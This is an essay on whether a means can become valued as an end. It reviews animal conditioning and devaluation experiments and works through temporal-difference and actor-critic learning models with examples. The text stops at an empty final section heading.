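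Rigoli conjectures instead that the number of contexts matters. If someone uses money in several town markets, it should become more valuable to her than to somebody who uses it in only one, even if both buy the same goods. The rationale is that if something is rewarding everywhere, it is safe to want it without checking the circumstances. Rigoli says that some circumstantial evidence fits this idea but that nobody has tested it systematically. The two ideas are hard to tell apart in everyday life because money buys many things in many places. An experimenter could separate them by pairing one cue with food and water in a single chamber and another with food alone in several chambers, then comparing how hard hungry rats work for each cue.

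### Are cues just signposts?

All the explanations so far assume that a cue strengthens the behaviour that produces it. The psychologist Timothy Shahan questioned this in a 2010 review. As his doctoral student Thrailkill summarises it, these cues, called conditioned reinforcers, may be a means of obtaining food and may not strengthen behaviour at all. On this view, a cue is like a road sign to a restaurant. Drivers follow the sign because it helps them find dinner, but seeing it does not reward them for the last turn they took.

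Much of the argument comes from experiments on observing responses, in which an animal works to find out whether food is available. L. B. Wyckoff ran the first of these in the early 1950s, using pigeons. Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues (2022) describe his procedure in *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*. Pecking a white key brought food every 30 seconds during some periods and nothing during others, and the periods alternated unpredictably. Stepping on a pedal turned the key red when food was available and green when it wasn't. The pedal had no effect on the food, but the pigeons readily learned to step on it.

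Shahan (2005), in *Rate of Conditioned Reinforcement Affects Observing Rate But Not Resistance to Change*, used a similar arrangement to test whether cues strengthen behaviour. He measured strength by persistence, reasoning that a stronger response should decline less when disrupted. Food was equally available in two alternating situations. In one, pecking an observing key could reveal the state of the food key about every 15 seconds, and in the other about every 60 seconds. The pigeons pecked the observing key more when the cues came more often. But when Shahan fed them before the session or stopped rewarding them, observing usually declined by a similar proportion in both situations.

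In later experiments that Thrailkill describes, Shahan and Christopher Podlesnik varied how well a cue predicted food. Pigeons worked faster for the better predictor, but how persistently they observed depended on how much food the situation provided overall. We would expect this if food strengthens behaviour and cues merely guide it. But that conclusion depends on measuring strength by persistence. If we measure it by response rate, as Skinner did, the same experiments show that cues have a considerable effect.

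Other results are less favourable to the signpost account. *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate* (Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez, 2006) looked at the effect of more frequent cues when the rate of food stayed the same. The findings were consistent with theories of choice in which cues and food work in similar ways. In Thrailkill's own experiment, pigeons earned tokens on a touchscreen and later exchanged them for food. Pecking was slightly but consistently more persistent where tokens came faster, which he calls weak support for the idea that tokens strengthen behaviour. But the extra tokens also brought extra food, which could explain the difference.

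### Paying for news

Wyckoff's pigeons could have saved effort by not pecking when the key turned green. In later experiments, the cue can't help the animal get food, because it appears only after the animal has chosen and nothing the animal does next affects whether food arrives. Animals still choose the option with informative cues, even when it provides less food. Ajuwon and colleagues report that pigeons and starlings prefer the informative option when it provides 80% less food than the alternative, and that rats will give up at least 20%.

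This is hard to square with the idea that animals value cues only as guides to food, since here the preference for cues leads them away from it. But conditioned reinforcement doesn't explain it easily either. Suppose one option brings food half the time after an ambiguous cue, and the other brings food one time in ten after a cue that guarantees it. If a cue's value is just the chance of food that it signals, the average values are:

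- ambiguous cue: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5
- guaranteed food, one time in ten: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The bird should choose the first option, even if the bad news on the other nine occasions has no negative effect on it. To prefer the second, it must give the good-news cue far more weight than its frequency justifies.

Animals may also find information rewarding because they dislike uncertainty. In that case, the cue's appeal would not come from pairing, and information would be a primary reinforcer like food. Experiments on pigeons mostly count against this. If information itself were the reward, a cue that only ever brought bad news should keep a pigeon observing as well as one that only brought good news, but Ajuwon and colleagues report that bad news alone did not keep pigeons observing. But they also describe monkeys that give up water to learn early how much water is coming, and whose neurons respond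 to this information much as they respond to primary rewards.

*Pavlovian-Instrumental Interaction in 'Observing Behavior'* offers a third explanation, in which cues for reward trigger an automatic bias that distorts choice, so that animals observe without valuing information. Animals will also give up only so much for information. *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food* reports that pigeons preferred getting food sooner, even when it was rare, to getting information faster.

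Animals that give up food for useless cues are motivated by something other than the total amount of food they get. The experiments don't show that this motive is an acquired end, because curiosity or an automatic bias could produce the same choices. The signpost account is more plausible for the persistence experiments than for these. It also doesn't easily explain why rats in a study by John Parkinson and colleagues learned a new response for a cue after illness had put them off the food it signalled.

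### Does extinction erase the value?

In the new-response test, each press shows the rat the light without any food, so the test gradually eliminates the effect it measures. Rigoli reports that conditioned reinforcers stop motivating animals after enough unrewarded presentations. The light may have lost its value, or the rat may have learned something new that suppresses that value.

Classically conditioned responses that have faded can return in a new chamber, which points to the second answer. Rigoli calls this reinstatement, though most researchers call it renewal and use "reinstatement" for the return of a response after the animal receives the reward again without the cue. Faded responses can also return after a delay, with no change of place. Some researchers think this happens for the same reason, because the passage of time also changes the context. The animal seems to have kept what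 it first learned, and to have also learned that the cue brings no food in a particular place and time.

Whether conditioned reinforcers recover in the same way is still an open question. To find out, an experimenter could let rats work for a light until they gave up, then move them to a different chamber and see whether they would learn a new response to turn on the light. If they did, giving up would be poor evidence that an animal no longer values a cue. But recovery would not show that the rats valued the light as an end, because they might have started to expect food again in the new chamber.

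A cue can also keep the value it got from another cue after that other cue is extinguished. In experiments by Rescorla and Ross Rizley, rats learned that a light signalled a shock and then that a tone signalled the light. The researchers then presented the light without the shock until the rats no longer feared it, but the rats still feared the tone.

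## How reinforcement learning computes the value of a means

In Rescorla and Rizley's experiment, the rats still feared the tone after the light had stopped frightening them. A rat would behave this way if it had stored a value for the tone itself, rather than predicting what would follow each time it heard the tone. Reinforcement learning has simple rules for learning this cached value. With specific numbers, we can also use these rules to calculate how long a means should stay valuable after its end has become worthless.

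### Learning from errors

In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed what became the most influential rule of conditioning. Rigoli gives it in a simple form for a single cue:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

Here V(t) is the cue's value on trial t, and R(t) is the reward that follows the cue on that trial. The prediction error, R(t) − V(t), is how much the reward exceeds or falls short of what the learner expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the learner corrects on each trial.

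Suppose a light comes before food worth 1, and α is 0.5. The light's value rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1. If food follows the light on only 80% of trials, the value eventually fluctuates around 0.8. This is the *p* × *E* of the train ticket, the chance of the end multiplied by its worth. The learner stores only this product, not the chance and the worth separately.

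When several cues occur together, the full rule subtracts their combined value from the reward. This explains blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats. A rat first learns that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light. Food follows the sound every time, but the rat learns nothing about the sound because the light already predicts all the food, which leaves no error to learn from. So pairing something with reward isn't always enough to make it valuable.

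The rule cannot pass value back along a chain. A chimpanzee that receives a token gets a grape only later, from the machine. If receiving the token counts as a trial, then R, V and the error are all 0, so the token never gains value, however valuable the machine has become. Even if we count the whole sequence as one trial that ends in a grape, the rule can't explain second-order conditioning, where a tone gains its power from a light without any food. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, list second-order conditioning among the phenomena the rule doesn't explain, and point out that the rule doesn't represent time within a trial.

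### Passing value back from the grape

In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule to events that unfold over time. In their temporal-difference rule, a learner that moves from one situation to the next updates the value of the situation it has just left:

V(s) becomes V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

- s is the situation the learner was in, and s′ is the one it moves to.
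- V(s) and V(s′) are the values it has stored for them, meaning its estimates of the total future reward from each.
- r is the reward it receives on the way from s to s′.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- α is the learning rate, as before.

The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. It is the difference between the old estimate, V(s), and one based on slightly more information, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new situation. The learner can therefore correct its estimate before it reaches the final outcome. It can learn to value a situation simply because that situation leads to another that it already values.

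Suppose a chimpanzee has a token, carries it to a machine and gets a grape. The grape is worth 1 and is the only reward. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let the values of the token and the machine start at 0. On each trial, the chimpanzee updates the token's value when it reaches the machine, then the machine's value when it gets the grape.

| After trial | Value of token | Value of machine |
|---|---|---|
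| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Many | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first trial, the token's value stays at 0 because the machine is still worth 0 when the chimpanzee reaches it. On the second trial, the machine is worth 0.5, so the token's value rises to 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. The machine's values match those of the light under the older rule because a reward directly follows the machine. The token's value ends up at 0.9 rather than 1 because the token is one step further from the grape. In a longer chain, value would move back one link per trial.

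The token's value changes only when the chimpanzee has a token and then moves to the next state. Suppose the chimpanzee had carried tokens to the machine while it was empty, and later learned, without any tokens, that the machine now gave grapes. The machine would be worth 1, but the token would still be worth 0. This fits Sharpe and colleagues' finding that rats wouldn't work for a sound whose link to sugar they could only infer.

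### The worthless grape

Suppose the chimpanzee has fully learned the values, and the grape then becomes worthless to it. Whether the token keeps its value depends on how the chimpanzee computes that value.

A planner works out the token's value at the moment of choice. It knows that the token leads to the machine and the machine to a grape, so it multiplies the grape's worth by 0.9. As soon as it knows that the grape is worth 0, the token is worth 0 as well. A learner that relies on cached values has to make the trip again, with r now at 0:

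| Trips since the grape became worthless | Planned value of token | Cached value of token | Cached value of machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.281 | 0.063 |

The first disappointing trip doesn't change the token's value, because the machine still has its old value when the chimpanzee arrives. The token's value falls only on the second trip, after the machine's value has dropped.

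A learner that stores only the product of chance and worth also can't tell which of the two has changed. An empty machine and a worthless grape both give an r of 0, so the cached values fall in the same way. If the commuter relied on cached values alone, she would respond to the strike and the closed office in the same way, by going to the station a few more times and gradually losing interest.

The cached value can be told apart from the residue in the ticket sum, the part of a means's worth that doesn't depend on its end, only after those trips have taken place. Suppose having a token were rewarding in itself, with an *r* of 0.2. The token would be worth 1.1 while the grape was good (0.2 + 0.9 × 1). After the grape became worthless, the token's value would fall and settle at 0.2, whereas the value of a token with no reward of its own would fall to 0. A cached value therefore explains why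 a means might stay valued for a while after its end loses value, but not why it would stay valued permanently.

### The critic as a conditioned reinforcer

A learner needs more than values to choose what to do. One common design, the actor-critic system, has two parts. The actor stores a tendency to take each action in each situation. The critic stores the values and computes the temporal-difference error. A positive error makes the actor more likely to repeat the action it has just taken, and a negative error makes it less likely to do so.

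Suppose a chimpanzee that has learned the full value of tokens lifts a handle for the first time, and a token drops out. The situation before the lift had a value of 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81, so the chimpanzee becomes more likely to lift the handle again, even though it has not received a grape. The token therefore passes the new-response test for a conditioned reinforcer. The critic supplies the reinforcement, because a jump in expected reward affects the actor as a real reward of the same size would.

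*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) illustrates why such a critic is useful with a rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze and reaches a dead end many steps later. If the rat learned only from food, it would have trouble working out which turn was the mistake. But if it has stored a value for each position, its expected reward drops as soon as it takes the wrong turn.

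The critic reinforces an action just as strongly when its values are out of date. If an experimenter made grapes worthless to the chimpanzee just before it first lifted the handle, the error would still be 0.81, and the chimpanzee would start working for tokens it could exchange only for grapes it no longer wanted. As it exchanged them, the tokens' cached value would fall as in the table above, until lifting the handle produced negative errors and the chimpanzee stopped.

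### What dopamine neurons add

The best-known evidence that brains follow rules similar to these comes from midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical long associated with reward. Schultz and colleagues compared recordings from single neurons in monkeys with the temporal-difference error.

In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons almost stopped firing when the juice would have come. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons responded in these ways.

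The errors in the token example follow the same pattern. On the first trial the error is 1 when the grape arrives. After full training it is 0 at the grape, 0.81 when a token appears unexpectedly, and −1 if the machine fails to deliver. The model also implies that if an animal has learned that one light leads to a second and the second to juice, leaving out the second light should make the neurons' firing dip, just as leaving out the juice does.

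A correlation of this kind doesn't show that dopamine causes learning, but later experiments came closer to showing it. Dudhabhate and Costa describe one in which researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking procedure. The rats then learned about the redundant cue, which they would normally have ignored. In other experiments, briefly silencing the neurons had the effect of a disappointing reward.

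The dopamine bursts were much the same for apple as for juice. Schultz and colleagues noted that an animal that learned only from this signal might approach food when it was thirsty. A cached value has the same defect, because it is a single number that doesn't record the end it came from. Wolfe's thirsty chimpanzees, who picked the chips that bought water, can't have relied on one such number for each chip. They must have planned, or stored separate values for each chip when hungry and when thirsty.

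Researchers have since found much that the original model doesn't predict. Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons differ from one another, and that many show nothing like a reward prediction error. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine release can ramp up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when the error should be close to 0, though a small change to the model can account for this. Other neurons respond when one reward replaces a different reward of similar value, so the signal doesn't always depend on value alone. When an experimenter devalues a particular food, the dopamine response to it drops immediately. A lower r would explain a drop in the response to the food itself, but an immediate drop in the response to a cue for the food would mean that the signal depends on planning as well as on cached values.

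*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) reports error-like dopamine signals in animals learning that one neutral cue followed another, before either cue was linked to reward. The same recording sites later showed ordinary reward prediction errors. Dopamine may therefore help animals learn what leads to what, which they need to know in order to plan. According to *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), dopamine in one part of the mouse brain strengthens whatever action the animal has been repeating, regardless of reward. This signal couldn't teach the mice which actions led to reward, but it helped turn actions they had already learned into habits. Some of Allport's examples may be habits of this kind, which persist even though the animal places no value on the action, cached or otherwise.

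The form of the learning rule is also disputed. Under the temporal-difference rule, each trial is another chance to correct the prediction error, so more trials in an hour should produce more learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice learned more from each trial when rewards were further apart, in proportion to the gap, so the number of trials in a fixed period made no difference to how much they learned. These results fit a model in which the animal looks back from a reward to find its cause. In one such model, which *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) summarises, dopamine signals that something caused a reward and is not a prediction error. If that is right, the learning rate in the token example shouldn't be constant, and the step-by-step values are only an illustration.

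None of this evidence, for or against the model, shows that a cue has become an end. The temporal-difference rule predicts that a neuron that used to fire for juice will come to fire for a light even when the light has no reward of its own and only raises the expectation of juice.

### Can a cached value become an end?

In the standard formalism, the reward function is part of the problem the learner faces, so learning changes the values but not the rewards. A backgammon program rewarded only for winning learns to assign high value to many board positions, and it will give up one position to reach a better one. Winning is still its only end. An engineer can attach rewards to good positions, a practice called reward shaping, but then the engineer, not the program, has changed the ends. In this formalism, a means can have any amount of value without becoming an end, so the strong version of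 the hypothesis is false by construction.

Rigoli thinks the reward function itself can change. First, a neutral cue acquires a cached value through classical conditioning. Later, when the animal is deciding what to do, that value enters the reward function it plans with, so the animal treats the cue as an outcome worth reaching, as it would food. His main evidence is Parkinson and colleagues' experiment with devalued food.

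Rigoli considers the objection that putting a cached value into the reward function is a category mistake, since a reward function specifies how good an outcome is in itself, while a cached value estimates rewards still to come. It would be like recording next year's rent as money already received. It could also lead a planner to count the same reward twice. If the planner gave the token a reward of 0.9 because it leads to a grape, then looked ahead and added another 0.9 for the grape, it would value the token at 1.8 even though the token can bring only one grape.

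He replies that the objection is too strict. Anyone who accepts that a reward function can be learned has to accept that something learned can enter it, and a cached value is a good candidate because it belongs to the cue itself. The token got its value of 0.9 from the grape, but that number contains no information about grapes, so the chimpanzee can use it without thinking of them. Similarly, Allport's adult motives have only a historical connection to the needs they grew out of.

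I think this is a good answer to the objection as stated, because whether an animal's rewards stay fixed is a fact about the animal, not a matter of definition.

 

Rigoli is less consistent when he rules out planning as a source of new ends "almost by definition", on the grounds that planning concerns what leads to what. If definitions can't prevent cached values from entering the reward function, they can't prevent ends reached by reasoning from entering it either.

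The evidence for the second step is weaker than the reply. An actor-critic system would also learn to press a lever for a cue after the food it signalled had lost all value, because the cue's cached value would reinforce the presses directly. It would do this without planning or adding anything to a reward function. A planner could produce the same behaviour if it looked ahead only as far as the cue and used the cached value to estimate everything beyond, as chess programs do when they stop searching and score the position. A rat that planned this way would be wrong about the cue's worth and wouldn't want the cue for its own sake.

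An experimenter could test part of this by training rats to press two levers for two different cues, both paired earlier with a food that is now worthless. The experimenter would then remove the levers, present one cue alone until it lost its value, and return the levers. Rats that were planning to obtain the cues should immediately press that cue's lever less than the other, while rats whose presses the critic had only strengthened should at first press both equally. An immediate difference would show that the rats were planning with the cue's value, but not whether they used that value as a reward or as an estimate.

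### Values in how the possibilities are divided

Rigoli and his critics both look for an animal's ends in the reward function. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of a learner's values may also lie in its state space, the way it divides up situations and actions. A learner can only store values for situations and actions that it tells apart.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, and she still divides her days at sunset. That first question affects what she eats, since starting with "spicy or not?" might have led to a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, and in a sense still holds her old values.

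A person's state space can hold information about values that her current rewards don't supply, and Aronowitz thinks the best explanation is that the state space is part of what she values. In some artificial agents, Aronowitz accepts, the state space only reflects values that lie elsewhere. If engineers build one robot to trim the hedges of a maze and another to find the way out, the first needs to represent the height of the hedges and the second needs only a floor plan. Each state space follows from the robot's rewards, its surroundings and the amount of computation required. In people, the way a state space divides up the world also depends on language, culture and personal history. In one experiment, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when somebody changed direction, in line with how the two languages describe motion. People are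 also slow to revise these divisions, because translating everything they know into a new scheme takes effort.

This would change what counts as a mistake. Hamza cares about birds, but when he buys windows he compares single with double panes and ignores the coating, even though he knows it matters more to birds. On the usual view, he should think about windows differently. On Aronowitz's view, he is ambivalent about birds and could resolve this by changing either his planning or his explicit concern. Zaid doesn't care about birds, but he has fallen into planning around the distinctions that matter to them after spending a lot of time with a brother who does care. Aronowitz holds that this gives Zaid some reason to start caring, though she isn't sure readers will find this intuitive.

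Masha's division of food into meat and dairy resembles a means that remains after its end is gone, since it once helped her keep the religious law. But dividing two things doesn't rank one above the other, so the division isn't yet a preference. Nobody would say that French speakers value changes of direction. Hamza may just have overlooked the birds. If he switched to coated windows as soon as the shop assistant mentioned them, it would be odd to say that part of him hadn't cared. Aronowitz knows of no study that has looked for people's past values in their present state spaces.

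The temporal-difference rule does imply a more modest version of her claim, that Wolfe's chimpanzees had to tell white chips from brass slugs before the chips could have a value that the slugs lacked. A chimpanzee that didn't distinguish them would store one value for both. With equal numbers of each, that value would fluctuate around 0.45, and the chimpanzee would work for slugs about as readily as for chips.

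## Experiments that remove the end and watch the means

Devaluation experiments test whether an animal stays interested in a means after the end loses its value. An experimenter first teaches a rat that a lever or a light leads to food. The experimenter then makes the food unappealing, usually by letting the rat eat some and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it sick. A milder method is to let the rat fill up on the food just before the test. If the rat cared about the lever or the light only because of the food, it should now lose interest in them.

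Researchers run the final test without food because pellets that disgusted the rat would punish each press, and the rat would soon stop, whatever had made it press in the first place. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* compares tests with and without food in rats that formed habits quickly after receiving amphetamine. Without food, rats that had learned to associate the pellets with sickness pressed as much as the others. When pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the others, unless they had also received a drug that blocks some dopamine receptors. A researcher who had run only the second test, on rats that had not received the dopamine blocker, might have wrongly concluded that their pressing had depended on the food's value all along.

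Unrewarded pressing declines anyway, so the experimenter also needs a comparison group that still likes the food. These rats eat the same food and get the same injections, but on different days, so they get just as sick without associating the sickness with the food.

### Working for the cue of a spoiled food

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) ran the most important experiment for the strong version of the hypothesis, reported in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*. According to Rigoli, the rats first saw a visual cue before receiving sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar with sickness. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but never any sugar, and the rats pressed it repeatedly.

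Habit doesn't explain this, because the rats had not learned to press the lever for sugar. A plan to get sugar doesn't explain it either, if the rats no longer wanted sugar. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, conclude that the cue had become an end in itself. Sharpe and colleagues conclude from the same result only that cached value is enough to make an animal work for a cue. Their reading is safer, because a critic with out-of-date values would reinforce the presses even if the rat had no new end.

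In *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007) repeated the experiment with flavoured sugar pellets. Over two to three weeks of training, a cue came before three pellets. Half the rats then had ten minutes with the pellets in their home cages, followed immediately by an injection of lithium chloride. After two or three such sessions, they stopped eating the pellets.

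For the test, the researchers removed the food cup and gave the rats a lever and a chain. One produced the food cue for a second, after every two responses on average, and the other produced a control cue that was not linked with food. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats responded more for the food cue than for the control cue (*p* = 0.043). Spoiling the food made no detectable difference (*p* > 0.62).

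This is fairly weak evidence that devaluation has no effect at all. The difference between the cues was only just significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in the spoiled group. The paper also lists 11 rats for this experiment, which doesn't match its reported statistics.

A second experiment strengthens the main result. Burke and colleagues damaged the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the brain, in 12 rats and gave 12 others a harmless infusion. The undamaged rats again worked more for the food cue, whether or not sickness had put them off the food, and their preference for it grew over three days. The researchers measured this preference as a ratio between the two responses, so it could have grown even if the rats were responding less overall.

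The brain-damaged rats worked no harder for the food cue than for the control cue, although they had learned to expect food after it just as well as the other rats. The goal-trackers also clearly understood their cue but made weaker efforts for it. Both results suggest that expecting food isn't enough to make a rat work for a cue. Some of the damage extended into a neighbouring region, though, so the basolateral amygdala may not be solely responsible.

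### A cue that stands for one flavour

Burke and colleagues also produced a cue that the rats seem to have valued only for its connection with a particular food. Five rats learned that one light led to pellets of one flavour, say banana, and another light to a second flavour, say grape. The rats liked both flavours equally. The researchers then added a sound to each light and followed both combinations with banana pellets.

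The sound that accompanied the banana light carried no new information, so the rats learned nothing about it, as in Kamin's blocking experiments. When the other sound accompanied the grape light, the rats got banana instead of the grape they expected. They could learn that this sound meant banana, but because banana was no better than grape, there was no error in value. A learner with only cached values would have had no reason to work for that sound.

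The rats worked more for this flavour sound than for the uninformative one, and about as much as for the original banana light. In a companion study, published in full in 2008, Burke and colleagues found that healthy rats completely stopped working for the flavour sound once the pellets were spoiled. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, worked normally for an ordinary food cue but would not work for the flavour sound even when the pellets had not been spoiled.

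The flavour sound behaves as the weak version of the hypothesis predicts. In the ticket sum, its appeal was all *p* × *E*, and it vanished when *E* fell to zero. An ordinary cue has a further appeal, which survives both the loss of the food's value and the loss of a brain area that rats need in order to work for a specific food. Burke and colleagues call this further appeal "general affect", meaning a good feeling that isn't tied to any particular outcome. It could be a residue *r*, as in Rigoli and Lennon's account, or a cached value that would fade with enough experience of the cue without food.

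If ordinary cues have both kinds of appeal, spoiling the food should remove one of them, and rats should work somewhat less. Burke and colleagues saw no drop in their earlier study. Either kind alone may be enough to produce full effort, or the study may have been too small to detect a partial loss.

The flavour sound also raises a problem for how researchers use this test. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* treats work for a cue as a good measure of the cue's own value, independent of any expectation of reward, because devaluation doesn't normally affect that work. But rats worked for the flavour sound because of the reward they associated with it. Reviewers of Sharpe and colleagues had similarly asked why planned value shouldn't also make an animal work for a cue. So the number of presses alone can't show whether a rat values a cue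 apart from its food; the experimenter has to devalue the food and count the presses again.

### First-order and second-order cues

In Rescorla's experiment with a light and a tone, devaluing the food ended the animals' responses to the light, which had come directly before food. Only the tone, which had come before the light, kept its effect. The result for the light seems at first to contradict Parkinson's experiment.

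Neither planning alone nor cached values alone can explain this. Cached values would have kept the animals responding to both cues for a while. The animals most likely learned different things about the two cues. Food regularly followed the light, so the light made them expect food. The tone came to signal something good without being tied to food, which had never followed it. Burke and colleagues explain second-order conditioning in a similar way.

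It is harder to explain why the light lost its effect in Rescorla's experiment while a similar cue kept its appeal in Parkinson's. If such a cue is both a means and an end, as Rigoli thinks, the two experiments may have measured different parts of its appeal. An animal has little reason to prepare for food it doesn't want, but it might still work to produce the cue.

*Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) reports a similar split. After the researchers devalued the food, rats still approached the cue but were less inclined to approach the place where food arrived. Devaluation can therefore weaken one response to a cue while another persists.

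The tone is a better candidate than the light for an acquired end, because the tone's effect didn't depend on the food even for the responses Rescorla measured. Rigoli's case would be much stronger if animals also worked to hear the tone after the food had lost its value, and kept working after any cached value should have faded. No one has run that test yet.

### Pressing out of habit

Lever pressing itself usually fits the weak version at first. In a study published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then paired the pellets with sickness. In a test without food, these rats pressed less than rats that had eaten the pellets and been sick on separate occasions.

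Longer training can change this. In a 1982 study by Adams, rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after he put them off the food, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked it. The usual explanation is that the second group had formed a habit rather than come to enjoy pressing. In a habit, the sight of the lever triggers the press without any thought of the food.

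In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that pressed as often as ever after the pellets had made them sick visited the food tray less often than rats that still liked the pellets. This is evidence that they knew the food was bad, but the knowledge affected their visits to the tray and not their pressing.

Such a habit supports neither version of the hypothesis. It doesn't depend on the value of the food, so it isn't a derived preference, and nothing suggests that the rat wants to press the lever, let alone for its own sake.

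The amount of training doesn't have a simple effect either. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained three groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. The lever produced food at unpredictable times, about once a minute at most. Before a three-minute test without food, each rat had an hour to fill up on either the training food or ordinary lab chow. Only the rats with 8 days of training pressed less after filling up on the training food. Habit could explain the lack of an effect after 16 days. The rats trained for 2 days had had little time to form a habit, so they may not yet have learned to connect the lever with that particular food.

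Researchers have struggled to show the same shift in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in a 2018 paper, *Shifting the balance between goals and habits*. They gave healthy volunteers extensive practice at earning rewards and then made some of the rewards worthless, but the extra practice didn't make people less sensitive to the loss. In 2022 Eva Pool and colleagues published a larger test, which four laboratories had planned in advance, and also found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that longer training made people with low levels of stress more habitual, and that highly stressed people acted out of habit from the start.

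People may form habits that they can override when they have time. To test this, Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people practise pressing a particular key for each symbol they saw, then learn new keys for some of the symbols (2019). When people had to respond very quickly, they often pressed the old keys, but with slightly more time they pressed the right ones. This could explain why ordinary devaluation tests, which let people respond at their own pace, so often find no habit, although the study itself didn't involve spoiling a reward.

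These failures make it less obvious that habit explains cases like Allport's workman, who kept up his standards when they cost him money. If repetition alone easily led people to keep doing things that no longer served their original purpose, experimenters should have had less trouble producing the effect. But pressing keys for a few days is a poor model of working as a joiner for a lifetime.

### Finding out what the food is worth

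A rat may also keep pressing because it doesn't know that the food has lost its value. Bernard Balleine's experiments make this a plausible explanation for Allport's full rats. Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then fed some of them until they were full. In a test without food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing produced food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials. They had only eaten this food when hungry, and Rigoli takes this to mean that they had to eat it when full to learn that it was no longer worth working for.

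Psychologists call this incentive learning, which means finding out by experience how good an outcome is in a given bodily state. The punishment problem also applies here, because full rats might stop as soon as unwanted food arrived, even if they had formed a habit. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, by Steven Byrnes, describes a thirst experiment in which Dickinson and Balleine avoided this problem. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and chain. Sugar water would have helped with thirst, but the rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain.

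Another set of rats had encountered the sugar water and pellets beforehand, with no lever or chain in the cage. Those that had been thirsty at the time later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Those that had been hungry showed no such preference. The early sessions couldn't have taught the rats anything about the lever, so the preference depended on having learned how good sugar water was when they were thirsty.

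Aversions can work the same way. *Preference vs Aversion*, a set of lecture notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, retells Dickinson's story of eating watermelon for the first time, then drinking red wine and falling ill. The next day he was thirsty and walked back to the melon stall. His appetite faded only when he saw the slices, and when he took a bite he found he couldn't stand them. The aversion had presumably formed overnight, but he had set out for the stall as though melon were still delicious. The notes cite a 1991 experiment by Balleine and Dickinson in which rats similarly kept ranking a sugar solution highly after becoming averse to it.

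In the ticket sum, Dickinson was right about *p*, the chance that the walk would bring him melon, but his estimate of *E* was out of date. This weakens the basic logic of devaluation. An animal's persistence isn't evidence of a new end until the animal has encountered the spoiled food again and learned that it dislikes it. Burke and colleagues' rats meet this condition, since they refused the pellets after two or three sessions. It would be hard to argue that they worked for the cue because they still thought the pellets were good.

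Incentive learning also complicates the idea of a fixed reward function. Food is a primary reinforcer, and a hungry rat doesn't have to learn to enjoy eating. But the value the rat gives a particular food when planning is partly learned, and can be wrong. This partly supports Rigoli's view that experience can change the reward function, but it doesn't show that experience can add a new source of reward, such as a light.

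### Wanting salt before tasting it

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published an experiment in 2013 that seems to contradict this. As Byrnes describes it, the rats had never lacked salt. From time to time, a small stick came out of the wall of the test cage with a sound, and eight seconds later a device sprayed intensely salty water into their mouths. The rats found the taste disgusting and soon began to avoid the stick, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

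The researchers then injected the rats with two chemicals that produce a strong craving for salt. The next time the stick came out, without any salty water, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it. They had never tasted salt while they needed it, so they couldn't have learned from experience that it would now taste good.

A simple cached value can't explain this. The rats had had only unpleasant experiences with the stick, so its cached value should have stayed negative until they had a better one. They must have connected the stick with salt, and their brains must have given salt a new value to suit their new need. The attraction was therefore derived from the salt, at least when it first appeared. But the experiment doesn't show whether the rats would have pressed a lever to make the stick come out, the test that Parkinson's rats passed.

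### Byrnes's proposal

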